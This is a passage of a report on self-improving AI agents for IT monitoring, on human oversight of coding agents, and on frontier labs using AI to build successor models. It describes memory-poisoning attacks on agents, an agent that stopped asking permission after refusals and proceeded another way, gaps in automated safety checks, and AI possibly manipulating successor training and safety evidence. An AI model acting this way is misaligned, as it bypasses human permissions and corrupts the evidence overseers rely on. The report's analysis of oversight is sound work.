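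The plan does not cover new tools and permissions if they give the agent a new job. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an FDA plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses. Even a broad plan covers only changes the manufacturer could foresee, whereas open-ended agents are attractive mainly because they may find improvements nobody expected.

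The company could instead limit what the agent's lessons can affect. For example, its plan could accept any note that passes the replay test, provided the note changes only the order of read-only searches and gives the agent no new permissions. The agent could then adopt "check certificates first" automatically, while a proposal to skip the database checks or connect to the payment provider's logs would need an engineer's approval. Such a plan might be too vague for the FDA, which wants specific changes, but it would be reasonable for the company's own use.

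## Whether a monitoring task needs an agent that changes itself

Even a limited plan for self-improvement takes work to write and enforce, so a company that only wants its servers monitored should first ask whether the agent needs to change itself. The answer varies between the jobs that make up monitoring.

### The jobs inside a monitoring task

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, divide the handling of a fault into six stages, from detecting it to learning from it afterwards. Their survey covers AIOps, the use of AI to run computer systems. For the alert agent, five jobs are enough:

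| Job | Access it needs | What it must remember | What has to change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | Reading measurements | What normal behaviour looks like | The definition of normal |
| Sorting alerts | Reading alerts and assigning them to teams | Known faults and who handles them | The lists of services and teams |
| Diagnosing the cause | Reading logs, measurements and recent releases | Procedures and past faults | Advice about new kinds of fault |
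| Reporting | Sending messages to engineers | The current incident | Very little |
| Repairing | Changing live systems | The earlier state, so that it can undo the change | The list of approved repairs |

Detecting faults hardly requires an agent, because an ordinary program can compare each new measurement with a normal range at almost no cost. Zhao and colleagues report that language models have detected faults directly from logs and measurements with mixed success and at high cost. A language model is more useful after an alarm, when someone has to decide which logs to read next.

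Some jobs besides repair also change things. If the agent closes an alert as a duplicate, engineers may never see it. If it raises an alarm threshold, it affects every later alert. Even a diagnostic test can do harm, for example by sending extra requests to a database that is already overloaded. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide tools into those that only read, those that run tests, and those that change the system.

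A repair can also hide the fault. In one example, a new release of a payment service gradually fills the memory. Restarting the service makes it fast again for a while, but only removing the release fixes the cause. An agent that learned from how quickly response times recovered would save the restart as a success.

### Why a fixed detector gets worse

A detector goes out of date when the system it monitors changes. If a web shop doubles its number of customers, a detector trained on last year's traffic may sound the alarm every afternoon. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate check for such changes. When the check finds one, the monitoring system pauses its alarms and retrains the detector on data from the new conditions. A real fault could go unnoticed during the pause.

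Teams can also retrain on a schedule. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches at the Dutch bank ING, using models that forecast how much processor capacity and memory the bank's servers will need over the next two weeks. Their data covered eight machines over about nine months, with one series of processor measurements and one of memory measurements per machine.

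One set of models never changed after its initial training. A second retrained every month, ING's usual practice. For the third set, a *drift detector* compared statistical features of the latest two weeks with those of an earlier eight-week period. If it found a change, the model retrained at the end of that week.

| When the model retrains | Retraining work | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | Fairly steady in most cases, but memory forecasts gradually worsened on five machines |
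| Every month | The standard for comparison | The standard for comparison |
| After a detected change | 50% to 67% less | Within 7% of monthly retraining on 15 of the 16 series, and 19% worse on the other |

The drift detector avoided at least half the retraining with little overall loss of accuracy. It did worst on a machine whose workload changed suddenly and briefly. After finding a change, the detector had to collect new reference data before it could look for another, so it probably missed some of the changes that followed. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest monthly retraining for machines like this and drift detection for the rest.

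These were forecasting models, and the sample was small, so the figures may not carry over to fault detection. But the study shows that a system can adapt without deciding how to change itself. A fixed schedule or a separate program can trigger the retraining. At ING, a data scientist checks each new model before it is deployed.

### How a detector can learn to accept a fault

A detector that learns continuously from live data may come to treat a fault as normal. Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, studied this problem in simulated radio monitors, which learn the usual background signal and raise an alarm when an unauthorised transmitter appears. If the transmitter stayed on, the monitor gradually absorbed its signal into the background and the alarm stopped.

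For a single monitor, the learning rule is

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta(x_t - b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the learned normal level, $x_t$ is the latest reading and $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate. Ardic and Koyuncu used $\eta = 0.015$, so each reading closes 1.5% of the gap between the two.

Suppose the web shop uses the same rule for its response time. The normal level is 200 milliseconds, and the alarm sounds when a reading is more than 50 milliseconds above the learned normal. A fault that suddenly adds 80 milliseconds triggers the alarm at once. After 32 more readings, the learned normal has risen enough to bring the gap below 50 milliseconds, so the alarm stops even though customers are still waiting 280 milliseconds.

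A slow fault may never trigger the alarm. If response times rise by $d$ milliseconds per reading, the gap settles at $d/\eta$. At half a millisecond per reading, the gap is about 33 milliseconds, which is below the threshold, so response times could double over 400 readings without an alarm. A detector that kept its original normal level would sound the alarm after about 100 readings.

A common defence is a gate that stops the detector from learning from suspicious readings. In Ardic and Koyuncu's simulations, a gate kept the alarm on, but the learned background then went out of date as real conditions drifted. A gate that checked only a smoothed average could also miss a transmitter that switched on and off, though checking each reading as well helped considerably. Neither check would catch the slow fault above with the same 50-millisecond threshold, because the gap never gets that large.

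Sharing what the monitors learn can spread the error. When neighbouring monitors combined their models without any defence, even a monitor that could not pick up the transmitter learned a distorted background. A company that pools data from several sites could have the same problem.

The web shop could add a second alarm with a fixed limit of 300 milliseconds that only an engineer can change. This alarm would catch the slow fault after about 200 readings, while the first detector continued to adapt. An engineer should also have to approve any written lesson that silences an alert. Otherwise, if engineers ignore a warning for a month, the alert agent might save a note that the warning is harmless.

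### What self-improvement added to OpsAgent

The case for learning is stronger in diagnosis than in detection, because new faults can require new advice as well as new thresholds. *OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a diagnosis system gains from its own experience.

In OpsAgent, an ordinary program first turns measurements, logs and records of requests into short descriptions. Three agents then work out when the fault began, what type it is and which component caused it. They review one another's answers before the system writes its report. All three run on a fairly small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

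OpsAgent improves itself in two ways. It retrains its agents by rewarding correct diagnoses and clear reasoning, with a larger model judging the reasoning. It also saves notes that link symptoms to lessons from correctly diagnosed cases, and retrieves those notes when similar symptoms appear. If two notes conflict, the newer one replaces the older one.

The researchers used OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 incidents from three computer systems. They set aside 60% of the incidents for learning and tested on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if every requested part was right.

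| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Same model with a simple reasoning prompt | 1.5% |
| OpsAgent without self-improvement | 8.3% |
| OpsAgent with retraining only | 10.5% |
| OpsAgent with saved notes only | 12.8% |
| OpsAgent with both | 16.5% |

Self-improvement doubled the score, but the score also depended heavily on the fixed design. When the researchers kept self-improvement but removed the program that prepares the data, the score fell to 2.3%. Without the agents' reviews of one another, it was 6.8%.

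OpsAgent's score rose as it learned from more incidents, from 8.3% with none to 12.0% with 20% of the incidents, 14.3% with 40% and 16.5% with 60%. These are 11, 16, 19 and 22 correct answers out of 133, so the trend is clear but the exact size of each step is uncertain.

Saved notes alone added six correct answers, retraining alone added three, and the two together added 11. A company could therefore get more than half of the combined gain while leaving the model's weights unchanged, which would make the system easier to inspect and reverse. The learning took place before the test, as in most of the coding experiments, so a company could also do that learning offline.

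In Lenovo's much larger deployment, OpsAgent handled 10,492 incidents over 53 days and diagnosed 84% correctly. About 70% of the incidents were routine, and OpsAgent got 97% of those right. It got only 54% of the harder ones right, even with up to three rounds of re-analysis. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher overall accuracy to the extra information in live alerts, which narrowed the search.

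Engineers carried out the repairs, and a successful repair confirmed the diagnosis. This gives OpsAgent better feedback than a user rating would. But engineers could learn that a diagnosis was wrong from a failed repair, so even a read-only agent can cause some harm through its advice.

Luo and colleagues say that OpsAgent later solved some complex incidents in one attempt after needing several for similar ones. They do not say how many incidents, and they report no comparison with a version that had learning switched off, so the 84% does not show how much self-improvement helped at Lenovo. Zhao and colleagues consider learning in OpsAgent and similar systems unvalidated, and found no study showing that a repeat fault became easier to resolve.

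### What a human-updated agent can do

Adobe's alert agent appears to save engineers a great deal of time, even though it does not improve itself. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes how the agent searches logs, consults written procedures and looks for recent code changes that might have caused a fault. When a new type of alert appears, people add the documents and tools it needs.

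Over twelve weeks and 250 alerts, the agent took an average of 2.3 minutes to produce a useful diagnosis. Before it was introduced, engineers had taken 18.4 minutes on similar alerts. The agent identified the faulty component in 88.4% of cases and the engineers in 82.4%. Differences between the two sets of alerts could explain the small difference in accuracy, but they less easily explain the difference in time.

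One alert about badly formatted web content occurred 72 times. Each occurrence needed a new diagnosis because the errors could be in different places, so remembering the previous answer would not have helped. The agent needed a good procedure, which its developers had already given it.

The OpsAgent and Adobe results both come from the systems' own developers. The two evaluations used different incidents and measures of success, so Adobe's higher percentage does not show that its agent is better. Together, the results suggest that an agent can be useful without self-improvement and that learning may make it more accurate.

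### Azure's ladder of autonomy

Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a system that also repairs network faults. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes separate agents that receive an incident, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. If the check fails, the system reverses the repair. Its authority depends on its level:

| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
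|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Supervised | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Handle approved kinds of incident without a person |
| 4 | Self-improving | Revise its own procedures based on results |

To move up a level, the agent must meet targets for success rate, speed and how often it takes unnecessary actions throughout a minimum trial period. During that period, it must also rarely need a rollback or a person to overrule it.

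Demotion can happen automatically. Too many failures on one type of incident reduce the agent's authority for that type, while a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. Frequent human overrides trigger a review.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. These results are impressive, but they come from a Microsoft employee describing a Microsoft system. The paper does not give the number of incidents or the promotion thresholds. It also does not report level 4 results separately, so it provides no evidence that self-improvement made the autonomous system better.

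Putting self-improvement at the top makes sense when an agent's revised procedure takes effect directly on a live network. But an agent can improve itself without much authority to act. OpsAgent, for example, learns from its cases while engineers make the repairs. A company should therefore decide separately what its agent may do and what the agent may change about itself.

Self-improvement also makes past performance a less reliable basis for promotion, because a record of successful repairs, like safety test results, can go out of date when the agent changes. Automatic demotion can limit the damage from a bad revision, but only after failures have started.

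### Why authority should follow the evidence

Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should gain authority only after tests at the new level show that its repairs work and have acceptable side effects. Accurate diagnosis is not enough, because an agent may identify the right fault and still choose a harmful repair.

Of the 22 language-model systems examined, 14 gave advice based on the information they received, and six could choose what to investigate but had read-only access. Only two could make changes, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. One was evaluated in a user study with 20 engineers, and the other in test environments.

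Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They find that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner as agents gain the power to change systems. They define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. By that definition, an alert agent that gives itself a restart tool has moved to a level for which it has no evidence.

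The best evidence for automatic repair in Zhao and colleagues' survey comes from Narya, a system that predates today's language-model agents. It predicts failures in cloud machines and chooses from a limited set of preventive actions. A fifteen-month comparison in production measured whether these actions helped. Such a test is much easier when the system can take only a few known actions.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend withdrawing an agent's authority when its tools, its working conditions or the evidence for granting that authority change substantially. If the alert agent rewrites itself four times a day, its team needs to decide in advance which changes are too small to require a new test.

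### Giving an agent only the autonomy it needs

OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, has a principle called *least agency*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving agents only the autonomy they need to perform safe, bounded tasks. The older principle of *least privilege* limits what a program can access, so an agent with read-only access may satisfy it and still have unnecessary freedom to rewrite its instructions.

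One reason to limit an agent's freedom to change itself is that attackers can exploit its memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes attacks that planted false information in an agent's memory and affected its behaviour long afterwards. An agent that cannot save anything between tasks avoids this risk.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives similar advice based on cost and performance. It recommends starting with the simplest solution and adding complexity only when doing so demonstrably improves results. A single call to a model, with relevant documents attached, is often enough. For predictable tasks that need several steps, developers can fix the order of the steps in code. An agent that chooses its own steps is more useful when nobody can predict what a task will require.

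For the web shop, a single model call could sort an alert or write a report, and a fixed sequence of checks could diagnose routine faults. Only unusual faults need an agent that chooses what to investigate. Fixed procedures can also improve an agent's performance. In a test that Zhao and colleagues cite, following standard operating procedures raised an agent's accuracy at locating faults from 35.5% to 64.0%.

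However, least agency can make a company miss useful lessons, because the company can't find out from an agent that isn't allowed to learn whether learning would have helped. Luo and colleagues argue that a system without feedback can gradually get worse as new kinds of incidents appear, and OpsAgent's results on the benchmark support letting such systems learn in some form.

A company can test this with a copy of its agent. The copy receives the same alerts, learns from the causes that engineers confirm, and writes diagnoses that nobody acts on. After three months, the team compares the copy with the live agent, which did not learn. If the copy did better, the team can transfer its useful notes to the live agent or let the live agent learn. Running both versions costs more but gives the team evidence before it grants the agent more autonomy.

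### Four versions of the alert agent

These invented figures illustrate the choice. Suppose the web shop receives 1,000 alerts a week and its agent initially diagnoses 85% of them correctly. If the agent isn't updated, changes to the shop reduce its accuracy by 2 percentage points a month. Each wrong diagnosis wastes 20 minutes of an engineer's time.

The human-updated version returns to 85% after each monthly update, which takes a day of work. The self-improving version again makes four changes a day, which take an engineer an hour to review. The example assumes, in this version's favor, that it stays at 85% and learns nothing harmful. The table shows the averages over six months.

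| Version | Average accuracy | Failures it may add | Oversight and updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79% | Advice that no longer fits the system | Occasional accuracy checks |
| Human-updated | 84% | Mistakes in new instructions | About 2 hours a week |
| Self-improving | 85% | Bad lessons, including a fault it treats as normal | About 7 hours a week |
| Self-expanding | Depends on the new access | Data leaks, harmful restarts and runaway costs | The same 7 hours, plus a review of each new tool or permission |

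A fixed agent is reasonable if the system rarely changes or the company needs the agent only briefly. In this example, monthly updates are clearly worthwhile because they prevent about 50 wrong diagnoses a week, which saves engineers nearly 17 hours for about 2 hours of work.

Self-improvement prevents another 10 wrong diagnoses a week, saving 3 hours and 20 minutes, and saves the 2 hours spent on manual updates. But reviewing the agent's changes takes 7 hours, so the company loses 1 hour and 40 minutes a week. If reviews still took 7 hours, the company would break even at about 1,500 alerts a week, slightly more than Lenovo's average of nearly 1,400.

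A self-improving agent also makes more sense if the system changes quickly. If accuracy fell by 6 points a month, engineers making two manual updates a month would spend about 9 hours a week on the updates and on wrong diagnoses. The self-improving version would still need only 7 hours of review. However, a single bad lesson that caused 20 wrong diagnoses would waste another 6 hours and 40 minutes. The company should allow live learning only if a test copy has shown a clear gain, engineers can confirm the causes of faults, and the agent has read-only access.

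Self-expansion is much harder to justify for monitoring. If access to the payment provider's logs would improve diagnosis, an engineer can grant it to any of the other versions. If automatic restarts would shorten outages, the company can test and approve them for particular servers. In both cases the benefit comes from the new access or permission, and letting the agent obtain it for itself saves only the time a person would take to decide.

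Temporary expansion within fixed limits is a reasonable exception. During a large outage, the agent could start up to four read-only helpers that share one spending limit and shut down when the investigation ends. It would read the logs faster without gaining lasting authority.

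## How teams running agents in production trade capability for control

Most teams that run agents in production have settled for something like the human-updated alert agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. All 20 teams and 86 of the survey respondents had a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers behind each survey figure varies.

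| What the teams did | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Used a model without retraining it | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Wrote prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help | 79% | 53 surveyed systems |
| Used software that optimises prompts automatically | 9% | 53 surveyed systems |
| Relied on people to evaluate the agent's work | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |

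Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage first, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the sequence. The one team that let its agent explore freely did so only in a sandbox, where automated tests verified the results.

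Prompt optimisers, which try out different instructions and keep those that score best, are the closest thing to self-improvement in the survey. The 9% of systems that used them amounts to about five. A team can run an optimiser before release and then leave the prompt unchanged, so the share of agents rewriting their own instructions during use was probably even smaller.

### Why the teams kept their agents simple

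Teams traded capability for control mainly because their agents were unreliable. They gave agents short tasks and few tools, and had a person approve the important steps. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners to rank their challenges, 38% ranked core technical performance, a category that includes reliability, first.

Model upgrades were another reason. Prompts and workflows become tuned to how one model behaves, and a newer model can break them even if it is more capable. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement. Retraining makes this worse, because the team has to pay to retrain again when the underlying model changes. The lessons that an agent saves for itself could also stop working with a new model.

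Many teams also had no good way to test a change. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between live versions. Two teams that needed such data, one in insurance and one in incident diagnosis, spent months collecting and labelling it. In insurance, an agent's mistake may become clear only long afterwards, through a financial loss or a delayed approval. A team in this position cannot run a useful acceptance test, so it has little basis for letting an agent change itself.

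Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents, which does nearly the same job as the alert agent, diagnoses incidents, writes a bug report and proposes a plan for an engineer to carry out. Its developers also put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the production tools, which hides the tools' inner workings. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found this hard to enforce when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

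These figures describe a small and unusual group. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the study excluded teams whose agents had failed before release. Even if the sample were random, a result of 14 teams out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams think rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

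The data also predate the models of 2026. Teams named Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 as their leading models, and better models have probably made longer runs practical since then. But teams that lack a test set will still lack one after switching to a better model, and frequent releases give teams more upgrades to cope with.

### How closely people check coding agents

Requiring a person to check an agent's work helps only if the person actually does so. Studies of software developers, who have used agents longer and more heavily than most, suggest their checking is uneven.

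Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

| Form of oversight | What a developer does |
|---|---|
| A priori control | Writes standing instructions and lists actions the agent must not take |
| Co-planning | Agrees a plan with the agent and divides the task into small pieces |
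| Real-time monitoring | Watches the agent work and stops it if necessary |
| Post hoc review | Reads and tests the result |

The developers rarely watched agents in real time, perhaps because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. They put most of their effort into reviewing the result, but there was a lot of code, and they had to reread it after every correction. So they took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least. One developer released a feature in Go, a language that had been new to them a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

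A newer study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens when an agent asks for permission. It included interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A third had become less careful about permission requests over time.

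Letting an agent run unwatched can be reasonable when little can go wrong, as when one interviewee had an agent write tests inside a single folder. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights. But some of their limits may be weaker than they think. After one interviewee refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

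Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to take similar care with its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September of that year. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so an action that left no trace in the code could easily go unnoticed.

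Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve agents' actions without careful review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. The amount of autonomy developers gave agents also depended much more on the developer than on the task. In a company without a shared policy, one engineer might therefore supervise agents closely while another hardly supervises them at all, even on the same production system.

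Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so respondents may check less than they report.

### How autonomy grows with experience

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

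Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. And someone who has turned off approvals has few ways to correct an agent other than interrupting it.

Independent data suggest that most correction comes after the agent has finished a turn. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from real users, people interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code, yet code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but people still missed some vulnerabilities despite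 objecting often.

Agents are also running for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The long turns did not suddenly get longer when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That conclusion deserves some caution because Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more. Even if a model can work for an hour, people may not be able to check all that it did.

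In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. On most plans, an automated check now reviews each action and blocks the ones that look dangerous (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with what companies report about themselves. PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production* cites an industry survey in which only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. One figure counts sessions and the other counts teams, but individual engineers may well be granting agents more autonomy than their company's policy allows.

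Other newer surveys show that agents are widely used but unevenly tested. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations used coding agents for production code, and 42% trusted agents to lead development work under human oversight. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 89% of organisations had some way to see what their agents did, but only 52.4% tested them offline on prepared tasks. None of these figures shows how many agents save their own lessons. Teams may be using such agents without having chosen to, since learned skills are on by default in products like Amazon's DevOps Agent.

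### A rule for deciding whether to adopt a feature

A team can make the trade between capability and control explicit. It should adopt a feature if the expected gain is greater than the added expected harm plus the cost of oversight:

$$G > pL + O$$

$G$ is the gain and $O$ is the cost of oversight, including the time that reviewers lose to false alarms. $p$ is the added chance that the feature causes a serious failure, and $L$ is the loss if it does. Failures that would have happened anyway don't count. If several kinds of failure are possible, the team adds up $pL$ for all of them. Rearranging gives the highest risk the team should accept:

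$$p < \frac{G - O}{L}$$

In an invented example, a company with 5,000 alerts a week is considering live learning for its alert agent. Live learning would save 19 hours of work a week compared with monthly updates by engineers, but reviewing the agent's lessons would take 7. At $100 an hour, the saving ($G$) is $1,900 and the review cost ($O$) is $700, which leaves $1,200 a week to set against possible harm.

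Suppose a seriously bad lesson wastes 20 hours of engineers' time, worth $2,000, if the agent can only read and report, but causes a $60,000 outage if the agent can restart servers.

| Added chance of a seriously bad lesson each week | Weekly result, read-only agent | Weekly result, agent that can restart servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,180 gain | $600 gain |
| 2% | $1,160 gain | Breaks even |
| 3% | $1,140 gain | $600 loss |
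| 10% | $1,000 gain | $4,800 loss |

For the read-only agent, learning is worthwhile unless a serious mistake happens in more than 60% of weeks. For the agent that can restart servers, the threshold is 2%.

The company can measure the other quantities fairly quickly. A few months with a test copy would show how many diagnoses improve, and a time sheet would show how much time the reviews take. But the company would need 149 weeks in a row (nearly three years) without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the weekly risk is below 2%, and the agent would keep changing during that time.

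This helps explain why so many teams choose read-only agents. They cannot determine $p$, so they reduce $L$ until $p$ hardly matters. In the example, a company with a read-only agent would still have made the right choice if it had believed the risk was 1% when it was really 10%.

Developers ask for much the same thing. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the responses, developers asked for more reliable agents, but in 59% they asked for agents that have firm limits, show what they are doing, or let people undo their actions. Limits and the ability to undo actions reduce the loss from a failure, and a clear record makes oversight easier.

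Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. At that rate, a team that required approval only for irreversible actions would review about eight in every thousand. However, the estimate comes from a model that judged each action separately, and a series of reversible actions can together have an irreversible effect.

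A good average doesn't rule out a loss that the company could not survive. If one outage would close the business, $p$ has to be far below the break-even point, however good the weekly figures look.

### How competition and time pressure bias the choice

The gain from a new feature shows up every week, whereas a serious failure may not happen for months. With a 3% weekly risk, the agent that can restart servers loses the company $600 a week on average. Yet the chance of no serious failure in the first ten weeks is

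$$0.97^{10} \approx 74\%.$$

About three in four companies would therefore have a successful trial. A rival that heard about these trials would hear mostly good news and feel pressure to adopt the feature too.

Some of the loss may also fall on people outside the company. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the company might count its legal costs and lost sales but not the harm to the customers. Its estimate of $L$ is then too low, and a competitor that counts the full harm will appear slower and more expensive.

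Time pressure affects oversight more directly. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." A developer surveyed by Wu and colleagues complained that the agent created more work than it solved, but added that "we are very pressured to use it". Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others also more often approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.21), and the survey cannot show which came first.

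A plan made in a quiet month can fail this way even if no one revises it. Suppose the company budgets 7 hours a week for reviewing lessons, but after a busy quarter the engineers spend only 2. The company appears to save $500 a week. But if the missing reviews raise the risk of a $60,000 outage by even one percentage point, expected harm rises by $600. The estimate of $p$ should therefore be based on how much reviewing staff will actually do in a bad week.

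### What caution costs

Too much caution can also make a company worse off. In the example, if live learning is harmless, a company that waits 149 weeks for proof gives up about $179,000, nearly the cost of three outages. Agents can also bring large gains in practice. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had agents that took minutes to finish a task and were still ten times as fast as the staff who did it before.

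Asking people to approve an agent's actions can take a lot of time and stop few dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

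Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each approval takes ten seconds. People would then spend about 28 hours on approvals for each dangerous command, and at the testers' rate they would stop roughly one in seven of the dangerous commands. Under the rule, replacing human approval with the automated check reduces both the harm and the time people spend on oversight.

The real advantage is probably smaller. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and the company was testing its own product. In a separate exercise by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the check still missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks after improvements. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check propose about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to use it, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful work.

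Burdensome controls can also lead people to work without any. The software company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant permission requests were driving its engineers to bypass permissions. Sandboxes avoid these constant requests, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs its own configuration, which also adds to the work of oversight.

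People do pay attention to approval requests that are larger and less frequent. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If the company in the example used the agent's lessons only for diagnosis and had an engineer approve each restart, it would still get most of the $1,200 a week while it learned how good the lessons were.

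## How frontier AI companies weigh AI that helps build its successors

Frontier AI companies also use agents to help build their next models. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents write training code, run experiments, and help test the resulting model. The company trains the new model, people decide whether to release it, and staff then use it to develop the next one. If AI systems could build more capable successors largely by themselves, and those successors could do the same, the process would be *recursive self-improvement*. Neither company says it has reached that point.

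When an agent edits its own harness, the result is text that people can read, but when agents help a company build a new model, the improvement ends up in the model's weights. People approve each new model after far more testing than a note saved by an alert agent would receive, but agents may have helped write the tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems used widely inside an AI company could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

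Read-only access suits many operations teams, but it is less useful to a frontier company because an agent that cannot write code or start experiments does little to speed up research.

### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed first-hand figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) |
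| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research staff's estimates of their own output, compared with working without AI | 4 times as much (median of 130 people, March 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour workdays (mid-August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to step in | Over half (six months to July 2026) |

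None of these figures measures how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that its staff probably overestimated their own output too. OpenAI's ratio counts hours, so an agent that works all night and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of its code that AI writes.

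For research as a whole, Anthropic's own estimate is much lower. In August, the company reported that AI assistance made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, shows how staff could produce four times as much while the whole effort speeds up by less than two. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

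$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

Making two-thirds of the work four times as fast only doubles the overall speed. Even if that two-thirds took no time, the overall speed would only triple. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where agents write code faster than people can review it.

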